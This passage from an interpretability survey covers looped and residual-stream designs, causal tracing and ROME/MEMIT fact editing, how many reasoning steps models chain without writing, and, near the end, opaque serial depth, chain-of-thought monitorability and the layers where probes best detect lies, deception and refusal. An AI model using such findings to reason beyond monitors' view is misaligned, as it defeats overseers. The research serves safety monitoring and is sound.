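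Looping helps more clearly on tasks that repeat the same step. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), models had to follow a chain of links in the prompt. Looped models solved the task, while ordinary models that ran the same number of layers did not, even with eight times as many parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models of up to 3 billion parameters. Both grown and looped models gained more from information in the prompt than ordinary models did, and relied more on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text.

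Looping also makes training less stable, because a change to one layer's weights affects every pass at once. *DeepLoop* (2026) addresses this by rescaling the residual connections, but tests the method only on models the size of GPT-2 Small and Medium.

### What the large models of 2026 changed

Several large open-weight models of 2026 have replaced the plain pre-norm sum, and some of their developers cite weak late layers as a reason.

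Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses attention residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the equation for the basic version, in which the input to layer l is

input = w₀v₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Here v₀ is the embedding, and each other v is an earlier layer's output. The weights w add up to 1, and the layer sets them by comparing a learned query vector with each output. The plain sum gives every output the same weight, whereas with attention residuals, layer 60 could give half its weight to the output of layer 12. A block version saves memory by adding up the outputs of neighbouring layers and weighting these sums instead.

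Moonshot's stated reason for the design is that each layer's share of a growing sum shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with the block version of the design. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the change lowered loss by about 0.017 and raised English GSM8K scores by 4.9 points. These results show that the design improves accuracy, but they don't show which layers do more.

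DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, keeps several parallel streams and mixes them at each layer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, made this stable by requiring that no mixing weight be negative and that every row and column of the mixing matrix add up to 1. If two streams hold the values 10 and 2, mixing them in proportions of 3 to 1 gives 8 and 4. The total stays at 12, so repeated mixing can't make the values explode. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the instability of earlier versions with many layers as the reason for the restriction, rather than weak late layers.

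*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes a way to study such models by deleting two streams, restoring one and measuring how much of the original prediction returns. The method can show whether the streams duplicate one another, but not how much the late layers contribute.

IQuest-Q1, with 320 billion parameters and 88 layers, normalises the stream once per layer, before attention:

z = Norm(h)

u = z + Norm(Attention(z))

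h′ = u + MLP(Norm(u))

The stream therefore can't keep growing from layer to layer. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) gives greater effective depth as the reason for this design. In a comparison on the same data, the full design needed about 52% of the computing power of a Qwen3-style model to reach the same loss. But the two models differed in other ways, and training loss doesn't measure how much the late layers do. IQuest-Q1 also uses looping, though only in a small extra layer that drafts tokens for the main model to check.

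Nobody appears to have repeated the main depth tests on Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 or IQuest-Q1, so the finding that the second half of the network adds little for later tokens may not hold for any of them. The closest evidence is the *DepthBench* result for small models with a design related to Kimi K3's.

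## Where do models recall facts, and does the place move with size?

Factual recall is convenient for studying where in a network a model does a particular task, because a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" has one right answer. Researchers can alter single hidden states and measure how the probability of "Seattle" changes. In three GPT-style models, they located the lookup of a subject's properties mainly in the first 40% of the layers. They found no sign that larger models do it later, but the comparison is rough, and the blocks that matter most may differ between model families.

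### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to locate facts. It runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves every token's hidden state at every layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
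3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but the experimenter resets one hidden state to its clean value and lets the later layers continue from there.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of how much each state helps. The score for one state is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 on a nearly identical prompt in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.301, that state's indirect effect would be 0.3.

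Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, got right. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and restoring a state helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that token's final state. The other was the last token of the subject ("le", since the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le"), about a third of the way through the network. Restoring a single state there recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

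A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers added, so this map shows where the information is present but not which block supplied it. To identify the source, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks. They did this for ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single block had almost no effect. At the last subject token, feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

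In a further test, they restored a state but kept that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer still did. The feed-forward blocks in between must therefore have been turning the subject's name into information useful for the answer.

Individual facts don't always follow the average. For "Windows Media Player", the first word was decisive for recalling Microsoft, presumably because "Windows" identifies the company better than "Player" does.

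### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and describe three steps:

1. Early feed-forward blocks enrich the last subject token with many properties of the subject.
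2. Attention brings the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token extracts the matching property from the subject.

For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" would accumulate information associated with the company, and the model would then select "Apple" from it at the last token.

The evidence for enrichment comes from applying the output matrix to the subject's state, as the logit lens does. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 top tokens were words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

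Geva and colleagues tested when information reaches the last token by blocking that token's attention to the subject in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before the property does.

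For 68% of the facts, the update from at least one attention block pointed to the final answer more strongly than to any other token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was selecting it from many candidates rather than copying the top one. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of an attention head already linked the subject to the answer. Attention therefore seems to store some knowledge, and a fact has no single location in this account.

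### Rewriting a fact

If a feed-forward block stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the block's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. The subject produces a key k, a pattern of activations inside the block, and the matrix turns it into a value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

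W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the output for any key perpendicular to k stays the same, so the edit leaves unrelated subjects alone.

ROME inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, by editing a single block. The false answer became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit.

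*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 97% of the time, compared with 21% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

### The lookup doesn't seem to move later in larger models

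The two editing papers identify layers in three models. The table shows the relative depth of those layers, counting from 1 (the papers count from 0).

| Model | Total layers | What the layers are | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 48 | State with the largest effect | 16 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 48 | Centre of the most effective run of feed-forward blocks | 18 | 0.38 |
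| GPT-J, 6B | 28 | Feed-forward blocks chosen by tracing | 4–9 | 0.14–0.32 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 44 | Feed-forward blocks that MEMIT edits | 7–11 | 0.16–0.25 |

The sites are at only roughly similar relative depths in the three models. All are in the first 40% of the network, but the site in GPT-2 XL is later than the midpoint of the range of edited layers in either larger model. GPT-NeoX has 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and nearly as many layers, yet its edited layers come earlier.

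The rows don't show that recall moves earlier with size, because they measure different things and GPT-2 XL arranges its attention and feed-forward blocks differently from the other two models. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are more alike. The middle of the range is layer 6.5 in GPT-J and layer 9 in GPT-NeoX. The same relative depth in GPT-NeoX would be about layer 10, so these two models fit a constant relative depth better than a constant layer number. But the GPT-NeoX range is a choice of layers to edit, not a measured peak.

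Meng and colleagues also traced two smaller GPT-2 models, with roughly 0.3 and 0.8 billion parameters. From these models up to GPT-NeoX, feed-forward blocks had strong effects at the last subject token, though the effects peaked at different layers in different models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at that token.

### Six Pythia models, one usable trace

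A family of models with the same design would allow a cleaner comparison. Liu and colleagues, who argue that deeper models enlarge existing groups of layers, tried this with six Pythia models, from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. They used a single prompt about the Space Needle. The five smaller models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise, so there was no probability to restore, and only the 12B model gave a usable trace.

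In that model, restoring any of the three subject tokens helped in an early group of layers, and restoring "downtown" helped in a later group. Liu and colleagues compared this trace with the published ones for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and concluded that both groups widen roughly in proportion to the model's depth. That claim is based on these four models, from three families, not on the six Pythia models.

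The ranges of layers that MEMIT edits don't show such widening. MEMIT edits six layers in GPT-J and five in GPT-NeoX, where a proportional range would cover nine or ten. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a good range for editing doesn't have to include every layer that matters in a trace.

Within each group, the recovered probability rose and fell from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that many layers hold noisy copies of the same information. But they used one prompt and one random draw of noise, so the fluctuations could be specific to that run. Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws for each prompt.

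A prompt's wording can also change the result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring such traces, reports that the trace pointed to layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but to layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, it pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. Shifts this large could easily hide a difference between two model sizes, so a comparison needs many facts that even the smallest model knows.

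### Qwen seems to rely more on early attention

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the GPT account holds in other model families. It covers 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model got right. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token had a large effect, as in the original work. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention blocks also had a large effect. In the 1.5B versions, this attention effect was concentrated around the fourth of 28 layers.

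A second test gave different results. Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept one type of block corrupted in the layer where that type's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the effect of restoring the state.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
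| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, feed-forward blocks matter most in all four models, and attention matters least in the two Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can reach the token by other routes when one attention block fails. They therefore removed the outputs of five consecutive layers at once and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Removing early attention this way substantially lowered the count in the Qwen-based models.

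Choe and colleagues conclude that factual recall in Qwen is concentrated in attention rather than in feed-forward blocks. Their results better support the weaker claim that Qwen needs early attention as well. As with deleted layers, a block can be necessary without storing any facts, for instance if early attention only joins the pieces of a name. The difference between the model families remained when they repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, so joining name pieces can't be the whole reason for it.

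Where a model recalls facts varies more with its family than with its size. Recall depended on early attention in Qwen2.5 at both 1.5B and 14B, and on early feed-forward blocks in Llama at both 1B and 8B. A DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama. Exceptions included Llama 3.2 3B, where removing early attention did the clearest damage. The number of attention heads, feed-forward width and vocabulary size did not explain the pattern.

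### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of their traces, because its edits generalised best in about the layers where the average trace peaked. Hase and colleagues checked this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many of the traces peaked outside the range that MEMIT edits, some in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20 of 28. ROME could still change these facts by editing layer 6.

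Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. A rise from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing results there, with a correlation of −0.13.

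The objection holds up well, at least for models of this size. One reason to discount the figures above is that ROME's average score was over 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the edited layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

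An edit may work at a layer other than the traced one because the residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs. If layers 16 to 20 contribute "Seattle", a large enough change at layer 6 could outweigh them. A successful edit would then show that a layer can control the answer, but not that it originally supplied it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things, but still consider tracing informative about where a model carries information.

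Tracing can still help with editing by identifying a broad region that works well on average, though not the best layer for a particular fact. It correctly identified the last subject token, and edits were considerably worse when Meng and colleagues applied MEMIT to late feed-forward blocks with weak traces.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions how much such edits reveal about knowledge. It reports that many individual traces don't show the division between feed-forward lookup and attention. It also uses ROME to edit grammar. An edit that made the model write "is" instead of "are" after "the authors" didn't change the verb it wrote after "the pilots". ROME may therefore change which words follow a particular phrase without changing more general knowledge.

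Selecting whole layers may also be too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead, and reports that its edits disturbed similar but unrelated facts less than methods based on causal tracing did.

### Larger and newer models

The basic pattern also appears in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including some of this kind. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in feed-forward blocks, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention.

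There is much less evidence for models above 30 billion parameters. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced factual recall in two mixture-of-experts models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from the Mixtral family. Even the smallest Mixtral model has about 47 billion parameters, though it uses only about 13 billion for each token.

The paper selected layer 44 in the Qwen3 model and layer 19 in Mixtral, then confirmed on new facts that restoring those layers helped. In Mixtral, restoring layer 21 helped slightly more than restoring layer 19 on the new facts, so the paper treats layer 19 as part of a broad middle band rather than the exact site. With a band this broad, we can't detect a modest shift with size.

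Within the selected layer, one expert in Qwen3 contributed more than comparable experts, while in Mixtral the effect depended on the whole set of experts the model chose for the token. Finding the right layer in a mixture-of-experts model may therefore not show which parts of that layer recall the fact.

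## Do harder problems use more layers?

Recalling who performed the song "Imagine" takes one lookup. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two, and the second can't start until the model has found John Lennon. If models work through such problems step by step, they should use more layers for harder ones.

Researchers who averaged over whole answers found almost no sign that models use more layers for harder problems. Others found a modest effect, mainly in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, when they looked only at the token where the model has to answer. Newer models can chain more steps without writing them down, but extra layers probably aren't the main reason.

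### Later steps need later layers

Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers and on to later tokens, but never back down. If layer 20 works out "John Lennon", layer 10 can't use the result to look up Lennon's wife, even if layer 10 stores that fact. A layer above 20 has to look it up. Each layer can do many things at once, but an 80-layer model can run at most 80 layers in sequence before it produces a token.

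A chain of thought gets around this limit. Once the model has written "John Lennon", those words enter at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run up to 8,000 layers in sequence, but only the choice of tokens passes from the last layer back to the first.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this idea as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of basic operations between one readable token and the next. A basic operation combines at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on this depth rises from 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times as many parameters.

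Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

serial depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text in tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. For a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × 82 = 2,624 operations for Llama 3.1 8B and 80 × 86 = 6,880 for Llama 3.1 70B. Doubling the width adds only four operations per layer, so the total depends almost entirely on the number of layers.

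### What theory proves about a fixed number of layers

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies two problems that seem to need many steps. One is tracking a changing state, such as which of several cups hides a ball after a long series of swaps, and the other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length, but a transformer can solve both if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

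The number of layers needed grows only logarithmically because a transformer can work on many parts of the input at once. Suppose a path has eight links. One round of computation can join neighbouring links into jumps of two, the next can join those into jumps of four, and a third completes the path. Doubling the length of the path adds only one round. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* proves related results by comparing layers to rounds of messages between computers. It also shows that logarithmic depth is close to the minimum for several graph problems if a well-known conjecture holds.

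Even logarithmic depth is probably too little for some problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. A model would need written reasoning to solve large problems of this kind.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't imply that an 80-layer model must fail at a four-step question. They also concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models use later layers for later steps.

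### Over whole answers, difficulty makes little difference

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use more layers on harder problems by measuring the depth score, which rises when later layers have more influence on later tokens. They used competition problems from the MATH dataset, which are labeled by difficulty, and questions from MQuAKE, which require a known number of hops, or lookups. With 20 random examples per level, the score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased, both in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in the Qwen 3 models.

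Another test measured the layer at which the model stops needing each token. In a calculation with several steps, the later numbers should stay necessary into later layers, because the model can't use them until it has the earlier results. In Llama, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but again the number didn't depend on the step.

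Results from Hu and colleagues support the same conclusion. By the cosine measure, all four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had a higher effective depth ratio on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) than on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. But in all four models, the ratio was 0.04 to 0.07 lower on the much harder AIME problems than on GSM8K, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the higher ratio on GSM8K.

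Training a model to write long chains of thought didn't raise the ratio either. The table gives the cosine ratios on AIME. The last column is for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length.

| Size | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 7B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

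Hu and colleagues conclude that these models reason better because they can work over longer texts, not because they compute more deeply on each token. The models learned to reason by imitation, so the result may not hold for models that learned through reinforcement learning.

### How an average can hide a deep computation

Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict. If two tokens out of 100 need ten extra layers each, the average rises by only 0.2 layers, which is probably too small a change to detect in an experiment with 20 problems per level. A hard problem may also need more written steps than an easy one, even if no single step is harder.

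Another limitation of the depth score is that it measures only a layer's influence on later tokens. When a model answers a two-hop question in one word, it can do the second lookup at the last token of the question and output the result immediately. The layers that did this lookup would add little to the score.

Curth and colleagues avoided both problems by using family stories that call for a one-word answer. In a short story, Ann might have a son, Ben, who has a sister, Cara, and the text would end with "Therefore, Cara is Ann's". The model has to produce "daughter" immediately. They used 100 stories for each number of hops from 2 to 10.

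In most of the smaller models, the right answer started to appear in the logit lens at the same layer however long the chain was. In Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

The logit lens results have some weaknesses. Stories with more hops are also longer, so part of the delay could come from the extra length. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the 10-hop stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that its training had prepared it for a different prompt format.

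They therefore used activation patching as a second test. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored single hidden states from the original story. This shows at which layer information about the relation leaves that word and at which layer it reaches the last token. In longer stories, the information generally left the word at an earlier layer. Models may therefore use more layers for harder problems partly by starting earlier, which a measure of when they finish would miss.

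### Finetuning can strengthen the effect

Curth and colleagues also finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. When they trained all the weights, answers to longer stories emerged at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general ability to predict text, and they did worse on stories with 11 to 15 hops, possibly because they had learned to use all their layers for ten hops and had none left for more.

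Training only small additions to the attention blocks preserved the models' language ability and worked on the longer stories too. In these models, answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of the number of hops, though patching still showed that the models used more layers to combine information for longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that models can't use more layers for reasoning without losing some that they need for ordinary text.

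Csordás and colleagues had less success when they finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The model seemed to use more depth, but on individual problems the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. By contrast, small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn to spread steps over their layers, but training on general text seems to encourage this only weakly.

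### A two-hop question, layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced questions such as the one about "Imagine" through six models. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that links the two facts. To exclude guesses, they dropped any question that a model could still answer after they removed the song or the word "performer".

They read hidden states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. If the copied state contains John Lennon, the model should then name and describe him. The table shows the average layers at which the bridge first became readable at "Imagine" and the answer first became readable at the final "is", for questions the models got right.

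| Model | Layers | Bridge | Answer | Relative depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 0.28 and 0.51 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 0.19 and 0.42 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 0.28 and 0.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 0.34 and 0.38 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 0.17 and 0.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 0.14 and 0.38 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at an earlier layer than the answer. Several tests, including blocking the last token's attention to "Imagine", showed that information passed from "Imagine" to the last token at layers that were, on average, between those two. This is good evidence that the models take the two steps in sequence.

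The answer was readable by about the middle of the network in all six models, which fits the finding that later layers mostly refine the prediction. Llama-3 70B has 48 more layers than the 8B model, but the two steps don't seem to be further apart in it. The average layers for the bridge and the answer are 3.6 apart in the 70B model and 4.6 apart in the 8B model. This comparison is rough because the bridge and the answer were readable with Patchscopes only in some cases, and not always for the same questions.

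Models can often recall both facts separately but fail to combine them. In four of the six models, the bridge became readable at a later layer on these failed questions than on successful ones. In Llama-3 8B, the average was layer 11.9, compared with 8.9 on successful questions. Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time some models identify a bridge such as John Lennon, the layers that could retrieve his wife's name have already run.

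They tested this by back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one so that the model can run those layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. It corrected about 57% in Llama-3 70B, so the problem remained even with 80 layers. However, a question counted as corrected if any choice of layers worked, and a 32-layer model offers nearly 500 choices. The result shows that the model often has the knowledge it needs, but it may overstate how often the model failed because of timing.

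*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that models combined two facts reliably when the second hop resembled those in their training data, but failed when it didn't, even if they knew both. The paper proposes looped models as a remedy because they run the same layers again, much as back-patching does.

Not every result fits a sequence of hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops, and the final answer often became readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate results. In *Hopping Too Late*, Llama-3 70B showed a similar pattern at the last token, where the answer became readable at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge at layer 35.2. The model had usually found the bridge earlier, at "Imagine", so it may not need to represent the bridge again at the last token. Patchscopes can also miss information that the model is already using,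 so the order in which entities become readable may differ from the order in which the model computes them.

### How many steps can models chain without writing?

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. One question in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because it has often seen the country and the actor's name together. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training data.

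*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out such shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Since the models can sometimes take both steps, a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain their failures, and how they learned the facts seems to matter more.

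In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested more recent models on real facts. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). The model had to give the answer immediately. The results for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from tests with filler tokens, which are explained below.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
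|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on the 4-hop questions. If each additional hop had reduced Gemini's accuracy by the same factor, Gemini would have answered about 19% of them correctly. The actual drop was sharper, which could mean that the model runs out of suitable layers, but the 4-hop questions may also be harder in other ways.

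The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated the scores.

Adding one more sequential step to a problem can make a model much less accurate. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it was right 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%, although it answered almost every single-fact question correctly.

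Models can chain more steps when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop and repeated the problem and tables several times. The model then solved all the two-hop and three-hop problems and more than 75% of the four-hop problems. It therefore has enough layers for four simple lookups, though recalling a fact from its weights may take more layers than finding one in a table.

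Even simple lookups in the prompt are hard for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Answering the question requires following one of these statements and then looking up a birth year. Guessing would score 33%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50% after training on 1 trillion tokens, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Models of this size typically have around 30 layers, far more than these two steps should need.

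### Is the growth due to depth, width or training?

The strongest evidence against depth as the main limit comes from filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but doesn't lengthen the longest sequence of layers leading to the answer, so the number of layers can't have been the only limit on the model's accuracy.

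A comparison across model generations also suggests that something besides depth has improved. The LessWrong writer MBaert (2026) estimates in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's 50% success horizon is about seven times GPT-4's and four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Yet OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

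Depth could still contribute a lot. In the path example, one more round of computation doubles the length of path a model can follow, so a modest increase in depth could have a large effect on some tasks. OpenAI hasn't published the depths of its models, but Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could plausibly be two or three times as deep as the company's best earlier models. They also cite reports that Astra may be a looped model.

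Sheffield and colleagues found that the serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, though Kimi K3 is a very recent exception. If open-weight models have become better at reasoning without writing out their steps, added depth is unlikely to be the main reason.

Width and training are therefore the more likely explanations, but they are hard to separate. Qwen2.5 7B is wider than the 1.5B model and has the same number of layers, and only the 7B model clearly settled easier family stories in earlier layers. That favours width, or the extra parameters that come with it. Training also matters, because in the experiments with finetuning and invented facts it changed how models of a fixed size used their layers or combined facts. Newer models aren't always better, since Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's questions. A cleaner test would be to train models that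 differ only in depth, or only in width, on the same data and count how many hops each can chain.

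## Where is safety-relevant computation, and does its place move with size

The developer of a safety monitor that probes a model's hidden states has to choose which layer to read. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, false statements are easiest to detect about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the network. Deception is easiest to detect at a similar depth in the few models tested. Refusal often appears somewhat earlier, but there is little evidence on whether its depth changes with model size. Results on awareness of being tested conflict too much to support recommending a depth.

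Most of these studies score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. They used two pairs of models, one pair based on Qwen with 28 layers and one based on Llama with 32. The models in each pair share a design, but only one refuses the harmful requests in the test. The researchers copied parts of that model's weights into the other and counted how many requests the hybrid refused.

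Most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks. In the Qwen pair, copying all of them made the hybrid refuse 61 of 100 harmful requests, while copying all the attention blocks made it refuse 8. Copying the feed-forward blocks also made it refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests.

Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward blocks in groups of four layers, adding the most useful remaining group at each step. Layers 8 to 11, counting from 0, were the first group added in all six searches. These layers sit at a relative depth of 0.32 to 0.43 in the Qwen pair and 0.28 to 0.38 in the Llama pair.

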